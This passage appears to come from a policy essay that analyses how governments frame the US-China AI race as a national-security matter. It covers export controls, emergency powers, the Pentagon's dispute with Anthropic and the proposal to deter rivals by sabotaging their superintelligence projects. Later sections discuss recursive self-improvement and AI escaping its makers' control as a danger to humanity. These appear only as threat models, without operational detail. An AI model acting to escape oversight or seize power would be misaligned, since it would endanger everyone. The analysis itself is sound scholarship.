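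In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several replies. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy would decide, and Anthropic supported strengthening American dominance. The companies combined these warnings with requests. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. OpenAI complained that state rules could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership instead. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage could drive developers abroad.

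All three companies were writing to officials who could grant their requests, and all three described a lead that the country might lose. In the passages Abiri quotes, none of them predicts the end of American independence. He argues that such language turns policy choices into "binary questions of national survival". Politicians may take it that way, but the survival claim is Abiri's interpretation of what the companies wrote.

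American politicians also mostly speak of leadership. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. President Trump's order that month set a goal of "global AI dominance". Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by innovating faster, and Vice President JD Vance warned an international summit in Paris that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum went further in 2025, saying the administration was concentrating on two existential threats: an Iranian nuclear weapon and losing the AI arms race to China. Burgum had the authority that Aschenbrenner lacked, but he did not explain how losing the race would threaten the country's survival.

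### Chinese official language

Abiri writes that Chinese party leaders present AI as "a zero-sum contest for national survival", but the statements he quotes are milder. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology, urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. Gao Wen, a computer scientist writing in the party's *People's Daily*, described AI as a commanding height in the competition among major powers.

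In July 2023, Zhang Jun, China's UN ambassador, came closer to naming an enemy when he told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing the development of others. This is a complaint about being unfairly held back, which need not threaten a state's survival. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, notes that the Chinese government has also rejected talk of a new cold war as an American smear.

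Chinese leaders may say something different in private. Abiri admits that their deliberations are opaque and that scholars have to infer their intentions from speeches and rule changes. Werner suggests that the frame could spread to Beijing because Chinese officials can read the warnings that American companies address to Washington. If those officials come to believe that the loser of the race will be permanently subordinate, they may see American restrictions as an existential threat and fear another "century of humiliation", the Chinese name for the period of foreign domination that began with the Opium War. Werner predicts this but cites no Chinese official who has said it.

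### What the discourse studies measure

Choosing quotations by hand can make almost any frame look dominant, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to be more systematic. They collected twenty-five texts from American government bodies, from technical organizations and experts, and from CNN and the *New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which ones appeared together.

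*Threat-based* language identifies an enemy and an urgent danger that justifies exceptional measures, while *risk-based* language describes possible future harms and recommends precautions. Both kinds occur within the American government. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created to advise the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the codings and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. The report mentioned China 696 times. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60 per cent of the codings and "regulation" 20.32 per cent.

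Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job explains much of the difference, since defence bodies look for adversaries and civilian departments look for things to regulate. Most of the threat-based government texts dated from Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to be sure that the president was the reason. Two of the twenty-five texts used neither kind of language.

The study measures hostility and urgency better than it measures fear for the state's existence. Threat-based language, by definition, describes an existential threat, but the researchers identified it by threat vocabulary and urgency. An author can mention China hundreds of times and discuss its army at length without suggesting that the United States might cease to exist.

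*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from the United States, the European Union and China published between 2023 and 2025. Guo and Zhang used a computer to record which terms appeared within the same fifteen words, then mapped the links between them.

| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
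| Term best linked to other well-connected terms | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Term most closely associated with safety | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

The top row shows the share of other terms each term is linked to. In the bottom row, zero means two terms appear together no more often than expected by chance, and one means they always appear together.

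Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as an information service that must not disturb social order. They call this *structural incommensurability* and argue that it would hinder cooperation even between governments that wanted it.

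Their American result looks fragile because "robustness" appears in only fifteen of the fifteen-word windows, the number a single mention would produce if the window moves one word at a time. The European link between safety and health is based on hundreds of windows. The Chinese result has more support than the American one, and it suggests a different fear from Aschenbrenner's. The danger in the Chinese texts is disorder at home, much as it was for the Eastern European governments Wæver studied.

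Foreign rivals are not among the leading terms that Guo and Zhang report for any of the three governments. This is partly because of the texts they chose, since few officials would describe AI as an existential threat in a regulation on product testing. But Guo and Zhang start from the premise that all three governments have already securitized AI, and the language they found is mostly that of ordinary administration.

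He and Heeks reviewed 62 publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", which they trace to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. Some of the critics they cite accuse people who use the phrase of exaggerating Chinese capabilities. One critic compared 61 notable American machine-learning models with 15 Chinese ones. This objection has become much weaker, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, according to figures Abiri cites.

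A small gap doesn't support the survival claim much either, because if a rival can catch up within months, neither side is likely to hold a lead long enough to subjugate the other. The claim also assumes that some future system will improve itself or disable its competitors so quickly that even a short lead becomes permanent. Aschenbrenner argued for that assumption at length, but most politicians who talk about the race never mention it.

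### Whether the public accepts the claim

In a 2025 Pew survey, 42 per cent of Americans named China as the greatest threat to their country, more than named any other state. But most Americans do not want to give up rules on AI to move faster. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In another Pew survey, 58 per cent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21 per cent that it would regulate too much.

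None of these questions was about whether Chinese AI could end American independence. Someone might believe it could and still want safety rules, perhaps because an unsafe American system would not help. Like the polls before the invasion of Iraq, these polls are better evidence of whether the public supports the proposed measure than of whether it believes in the threat. They suggest that a politician who wants to abandon safety rules to win the AI race cannot count on public support.

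### The measures and their stated reasons

The United States has taken several measures that its officials connect with AI rivalry. Most stay within ordinary law or use emergency powers that the law provides. The official justifications for these measures seldom mention survival.

Export controls are the oldest of these measures. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing military uses and human rights abuses. Shortly before, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

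Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, issued a rule to prevent this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. They also need licences for certain sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

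BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to prevent the use of sensitive technology in ways that "threaten U.S. national security", but it made no claim about survival. The bureau acted under a permanent statute and invited comments for sixty days, though it put the rule into effect without waiting for them. Of the four grades, the rule belongs in the one for extra priority and money, though the label fits loosely because the government used regulatory power instead of spending.

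Trump has also relaxed the controls. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Some lawyers had already objected to a similar arrangement for a weaker chip, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A government that believed Chinese AI could end American independence would be very unlikely to let Nvidia sell China the chips to build it in exchange for a share of the revenue.

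The use of energy-emergency powers is closer to what the theory describes. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency. He wrote that inadequate energy supplies left the country vulnerable to hostile foreign actors and posed an "imminent and growing threat" to its prosperity and national security. Three days later he told the World Economic Forum that he would use emergency powers to speed up building power plants for AI. The Energy Department used a separate emergency power to keep ageing power stations open, beginning that May with a Michigan coal plant that was about to close.

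The law provides these emergency powers, but fifteen states sued over the declaration, arguing that there was no real emergency. When Chris Wright, the energy secretary, published a study of the grid in July, he said that the AI race would require much more power. Burgum, who helped to run energy policy, spoke of an existential threat. But the formal orders were based on concerns about energy supply, which would have existed without China. The order for the Michigan plant, for example, cited a risk of electricity shortages in the Midwest.

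The government went further legally in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military on the condition that they not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Congress had created the designation mainly to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

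This was at least a strained reading of the law. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

Hegseth and Trump argued mainly that a private company must not dictate to the armed forces. International rivalry was less prominent in their case. In a January strategy memorandum, Hegseth had called moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said during the dispute that the military had to be ready for what China was doing. The word "existential" came from Amodei, on the other side of the dispute, who opened his public statement by affirming the existential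 importance of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He then explained why he would not lift the two restrictions, accepting that survival was at stake but not every measure proposed in its name.

Speakers cite China most directly in *resistance to regulation*, which is also the hardest measure to grade. When Trump took office in 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration called the order's requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the ban's supporters warned that China would win without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and said the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy.

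Officials and companies cited the rival to keep legislatures from making new rules, rather than to seek permission to break existing ones. Repealing an executive order or voting on a bill is ordinary politics, so most of this resistance does not reach even the mildest grade. The Senate's vote also shows that an important audience rejected the measure, whatever its members thought of the threat.

Abiri finds a weaker version of the same pattern in China. In July 2023 regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". They probably dropped the requirement partly to help Chinese companies compete, but a government that feared its rival above all else would presumably have relaxed the political controls too.

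### The autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and it doesn't suspend any rules or create emergency powers. An executive order issued the same day made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI. The accord weakens the argument that any safeguard helps China, since companies that had made versions of that argument have now promised some safeguards.

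Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists the groups the Force would consult, including consumers, religious organizations and AI companies. The Force has 120 days to report on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also consider whether laboratories should have to report security breaches to the government. Clayton has compared the task to how financial regulators manage risk. Democratic critics complained that Congress had not authorized the Force and that it might achieve little.

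Most of this work is risk-based, in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, but Clayton has also used the language of rivalry. In October the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI on charges of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Clayton responded that winning the race was "a national security prerogative" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). He told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical capability and that the United States had to stay ahead of them. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* notes that he did not accuse any government of planting the device.

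Meanwhile, in late September, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was due to meet by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for the third time that year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects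 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI.

Talks alone do not show that either government has stopped treating AI as a matter of national survival. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when each knew the other could destroy it. Fear for survival can be a reason to talk to a rival, and an incident channel would be useful to two governments preparing for the worst.

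Trump's handling of the chip controls is better evidence against the frame. In November his treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and said he understood both sides. If Trump had believed those chips threatened national survival, he would have had little reason to sympathize with a delay that protected a trade truce.

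Others in Washington take a harder line. The House has passed a bill to control remote access to chips, and senators have proposed that Congress review licences for sales to China. The new chip rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to return at the end of November unless Beijing extended the suspension. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Trump had also planned to ask Xi in Shenzhen to buy more from American farmers.

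## Proposals to sabotage or strike rival AI programmes

Export controls slow a rival by limiting what it can buy. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), describes a harsher method, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that prepares training data for AI models. The proposed sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, so it would cover both halves of State A's plan.

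Their argument has four premises: a government would see a rival's approach to superintelligence as a threat to its own survival, it would be able to disable the rival's project, the prospect of sabotage would therefore deter the attempt, and this deterrence already exists between the leading AI powers. Critics disputed all four, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to many of their objections that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

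### The premises and the objections to them

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that a rival's AI could threaten the survival of a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that an attacker could not be sure of destroying every enemy missile at once, whatever AI system it had. The attacker could not rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its command systems off any network. In his view, even a far richer and better-armed country could not safely invade.

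In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either side would gain a large enough lead, since China was only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough once AI systems carry out AI research without human help, a process they call "intelligence recursion", because the state that started first might reach superintelligence while its rival was still catching up. They do not respond to Fearon, whose chapter came out the same month as their reply.

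This answer is stronger on the size of the lead than on nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences and cyberweapons that might undermine nuclear deterrence, but do not explain how a leader could trust them to work the first time. Their premise can still hold, because it concerns what governments would believe. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, notes in the same collection that leaders might attack out of fear of a disarming strike even if such a strike were technically impossible. He also thinks China might not want to stop American progress, since it could let the Americans go first and then copy and apply the results.

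Another RAND researcher doubts that states could disable a rival's project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need data centres that cost billions and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. They add that laboratories guard their secrets poorly, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and a state that paused to protect all of these would lose time in the race.

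They are probably right about the present, but the weakness may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that each side might run out of methods of sabotage as the other repairs its defences, and notes that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let a rival government in. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Ministers would have to justify to parliament leaving the country's most valuable laboratories exposed to its main adversary.

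The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a rival. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose State B values its programme at 100 and sees a 60 per cent chance that State A will sabotage it. B loses 100 for certain if it stops and 60 on average if it carries on. On these invented figures, B carries on unless an attack would also do at least 67 worth of damage to other things.

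Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful without stopping the whole programme. It could steer B away from the riskiest methods, such as recursion, and force it to spend money on protection. If B could satisfy A by giving up research worth 30, it would lose 30 by complying and 60 by defying A, so it would comply. This is a good answer, but it works only if B believes that A will leave the rest of the programme alone. It is also weaker than the claim that no state can make a successful bid for dominance.

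The threat of attack must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with mild sabotage and escalating gradually to show how serious the attacker is, but each step would also give the victim a chance to retaliate.

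Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough odds for a version of the argument in which China threatens the United States. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent.

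The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious attacks, and about a 17 per cent chance that the United States would suffer them and refuse to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, sabotage would often happen, and two nuclear powers might then have to find a way to stop fighting.

The claim that MAIM is already the default is the weakest of the four. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right about how norms will change, but if MAIM depends on that change, it is not yet the default.

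They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Years of threats and sabotage did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, and a much larger war began eight months after the strikes of June 2025. If MAIM follows this pattern, it may be better at damaging AI programmes than at preventing war.

### A forecast that can work as a security claim

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has all three parts of the plot that the Copenhagen School describes, which are an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. The point of no return is recursive self-improvement by AI, because it might soon make the leader too strong to stop. The immediate way out is sabotage, though MAIM's advocates hope that inspections will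 later replace much of it.

The speakers are less typical, since none of the three original authors held government office when they published. They also do not name one country as the victim, arguing that any capable state would feel endangered if another, including the United States, raced ahead. This makes the paper closer to a prediction that governments will securitize AI than to an ordinary securitizing move.

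But officials might also learn from the prediction what they are expected to fear and how others expect them to respond. A general in Beijing who reads that Washington would naturally sabotage a Chinese project has a new reason to prepare an attack on an American one. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper is unclear about whether it predicts or recommends MAIM. Delaney later concluded that the paper does both, arguing that MAIM already exists and that states should make it more stable.

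Calling sabotage the "default" also changes who has to justify themselves. If every serious state does it, an official in A who wants to leave B alone has to explain why A should be the exception. Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival laboratories, and that cyber commands need little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centres. Didier Bigo studies this kind of routine security work.

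Someone would still have to order an attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect that decision to become easier. They think norms should become more accepting of disruption "in the name of self-preservation", after which governments would not find such disruption difficult to justify at home or abroad. If they are right, an act that now counts as an open breach of the Charter could become accepted policy without any change to the Charter itself.

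Other parts of the proposal would narrow the scope of the emergency. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to discuss which projects alarm them, agree on escalation steps and let each other verify what their data centres are doing. Such talks would resemble the détente bargaining that Wæver studied. A state could pursue most of this without threatening a strike.

### What lawyers have written about sabotaging AI

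Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to a legal argument in their reply to Rehman and his colleagues, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They say this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and sabotage could be a proportionate response. Several of these terms are also used in law, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention Article 2(4) or Article 51 of the UN Charter, or consider whether developing software can be an armed attack.

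Before the MAIM paper appeared, two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, asked in a post for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to train AI. They think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development amounts to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. They also doubt that it usually amounts to unlawful intervention in American affairs. If it did, the United States might be able to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop violating international law.

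Corn and Jensen think some sabotage could be lawful. Most cyber operations do too little damage to count as force, so the attacker would not need to plead self-defence. It would still have to respect the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide. On their reading, an operation's legality depends largely on whether the attacker intends either to dictate China's actions or to deprive it of a protected prerogative. They say they are not recommending such operations.

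Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can deter a rival only if the rival knows it must change its AI policy or suffer sabotage. That demand is close to what lawyers mean by coercion. A state that secretly corrupts some data to slow a rival down can more easily argue that it is not dictating the rival's choices.

States disagree about whether a cyber operation that involves neither force nor intervention can violate sovereignty, which leaves some legal room for such operations. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, the United Kingdom has declined to accept sovereignty as a separate binding rule in these cases. This position leaves more freedom both for British cyber operations and for operations against Britain.

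A strike on a data centre is a use of force, and publicly threatening one would probably breach the UN Charter as well. A nuclear power that promises to retaliate can claim to be threatening self-defence against an attack, whereas a state following MAIM threatens to attack in response to research. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and nuclear deterrence as retaliation, but they treat this as a difference in strategy and do not discuss its legal implications.

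Article XII of a draft treaty to protect all of humanity, published by If Anyone Builds It, cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence, but it doesn't show that existing law supports this. Corn and Jensen mention a more promising exception based on consent. Two rivals could agree in advance that each may inspect the other's data centres and perhaps shut down forbidden work. A state that relied on such an agreement would have much less need to argue over whether a threat is imminent.

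### Why a data centre is a harder case than a reactor

When Israel defended its attack on Iran in June 2025, it could cite findings by international inspectors, who can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. No comparable body inspects AI programmes, and outsiders have less to measure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

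A large data centre is easy to see, but outside observers cannot tell whether its machines are being used to improve a search engine or to design a better AI researcher. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI often work in exactly the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors might need access to a country's military and commercial secrets.

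AI companies discuss their aims more openly than secret weapons programmes usually do. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, can quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how AI could speed up AI research. But such statements show a company's ambitions and give little evidence of how close it is to achieving them, and a company seeking investors has reason to sound close.

Even with perfect access, states would need to know what to look for. Nuclear inspectors have agreed quantities and levels of enrichment to check against. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that an earlier proposal to enforce a halt to AI development assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. MAIM needs a similar threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but Wildeford and Delaney think a state could approach any such line in many small steps, none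 of which would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can also deter, and that the law uses vague words such as "reasonable". But a court decides what was reasonable after hearing both sides, whereas A's cabinet would decide alone and in secret whether B had crossed a line that nobody had defined.

Private companies do much of the AI development. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the role of non-state developers among the differences between the two fields that critics raise. In the United States, companies make many of the decisions that MAIM would try to influence. A threat against the US government would work only if officials knew what the companies were doing and could stop them.

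Private ownership of a data centre does not make a strike on it lawful, since the explosion would still be force against the state where the building stands. It also makes the harm harder to contain. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that a 2021 fire at one data centre in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. The people inside are mostly civilians. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether they could lose their protection in wartime if their work counted as taking a direct part in the fighting.

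Finally, a state that calls a rival's AI programme an existential threat is likely to be running a similar programme itself. The accusations against Iran are a partial precedent, since Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and the United States has thousands. But Iran had promised by treaty not to acquire them, so its accusers could cite an obligation that bound Iran and not themselves. No treaty allows some states to build superintelligence while forbidding others.

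*Superintelligence Strategy* also advises the United States to strengthen its own AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve sabotage for a rival seeking complete power, but a government that follows all this advice may appear to its rival to be seeking complete power itself. The government could also have mixed motives for a strike. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

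A state with little AI of its own could make the claim with less hypocrisy. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Russia would also lose fewer data centres if the United States retaliated in kind, so the threat of retaliation would deter it less.

### If progress leaves little time to deliberate

Someone could accept all these difficulties and still argue that they make early action more necessary. If A can't see B's progress clearly and recursion moves quickly, A may not get convincing evidence until almost no time is left. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, suggests that recursion might take only days or weeks. A cabinet with a few days could not commission a second estimate, consult allies and wait for a careful legal opinion.

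Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. That supports their case for deterrence but weakens any argument that there is no time for legal process. If it took only a weekend, there would be too little time for either legal process or sabotage.

The difficult cases are in between. If recursion took several months, A might not know what was happening for many weeks, and its officials might argue about the evidence for several more. The cabinet might then have a few days to decide. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Mueller, warns that a state that thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent may feel compelled to strike first. Sarah Kreps, also in that collection, sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty, and argues that a race that is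 both faster and more open could reduce miscalculation.

Governments can prepare for a short deadline by having lawyers review possible operations in advance, rule some out and specify what evidence a minister must see before approving the rest. Delaney lists contingency plans among the policies that would suit a government in favour of MAIM. Such planning would preserve some legal review, but it would also give frightened ministers a finished plan for attacking B, and it could not make the forecast any more certain when they had to decide.

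### What governments have done

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted MAIM as policy, and there is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged a rival's programme to prevent superintelligence. Covert operations might have gone unnoticed, and a state that had prepared one would have good reason to keep it secret. But a threat deters only rivals who know about it, so a working MAIM regime ought to leave some public or diplomatic trace.

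American policy has given rivals plenty of reason to make such a threat. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion article from September 2026, contrasts the warnings in *Superintelligence Strategy* with an executive order that described a race for technological dominance as comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. That month President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." China complained about export controls and kept negotiating. It may not have believed that any American company was close to superintelligence, but its response gives little support to the idea that MAIM is already the default.

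The nearest physical precedent came from an ordinary war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that debris from a downed drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain. Just Security published an analysis of whether such buildings are lawful targets under the law of armed conflict, which applies once a war has begun. The strikes showed that a state will attack commercial data centres, but they were not an attempt to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

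Researchers have also proposed ways to manage the rivalry without sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, a government considering sabotage should seek talks with its rival first.

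## Treating AI as a threat to humanity or as an ordinary risk

The *humanity frame* is the claim that advanced AI threatens the human species, whoever builds it. State A's advisers could have told their head of government that B's system might escape its makers' control and kill people in both countries. Ministers who believed this would also have to worry about A's own programme, and rivals would find it easier to talk if they feared the same thing.

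### Security above the level of the state

The Copenhagen School built securitization theory around states and nations. In their 1998 book, they observed that appeals on behalf of all humanity seldom moved people as strongly as appeals on behalf of these smaller groups. In a 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver used the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization on a larger scale than the state. Their main example was the Cold War, in which each side claimed that a way of life shared by many countries was in danger, and governments far from Washington or Moscow presented local conflicts as part of that struggle.

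The article distinguishes claims made for a universal ideology from claims about physical dangers to the whole planet, such as nuclear war or global warming. Aschenbrenner's appeal to the "free world" is ideological, while the claim that AI threatens humanity is about a physical danger.

Nobody has the formal authority to declare an emergency for humanity. A scientist can claim that one exists, but only governments can stop a weapons programme or close a laboratory. The scientist therefore has to persuade the great powers, each of which also has its own nation to protect.

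### Sears on why great powers fail to act

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why governments so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. He completed it just before he died in March 2023. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reprints the abstract.

Sears argued that the great powers face two competing accounts of a danger, one in which it threatens humanity and requires joint restraint, and another in which the danger is a rival and each state needs more power to meet it. The great powers may agree on extraordinary action when the humanity account prevails. If the national account prevails instead, leaders fear the rival more than the threat to everyone, an outcome Sears called *macrosecuritization failure*.

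He expected three conditions to affect which account prevails. The first is the stability of the distribution of power, since a state that expects a rival to overtake it has more reason to fear that rival. The second is the strength and interests of the groups making each claim at home, since scientists who want to control a weapon may face armed services that want to have it. The third is what political leaders believe about the danger.

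Sears surveyed ten episodes, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and biodiversity loss. He studied three in depth: the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. An episode counts as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to be heard calls a danger an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do too little to reduce or neutralize the threat.

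To apply this rule, a researcher has to judge how great the danger really was, which securitization theory usually avoids. The rule also combines cases where governments reject the claim with cases where they accept it but choose a remedy that doesn't work. Sears's explanation is mainly about rejection.

### The control of atomic energy after 1945

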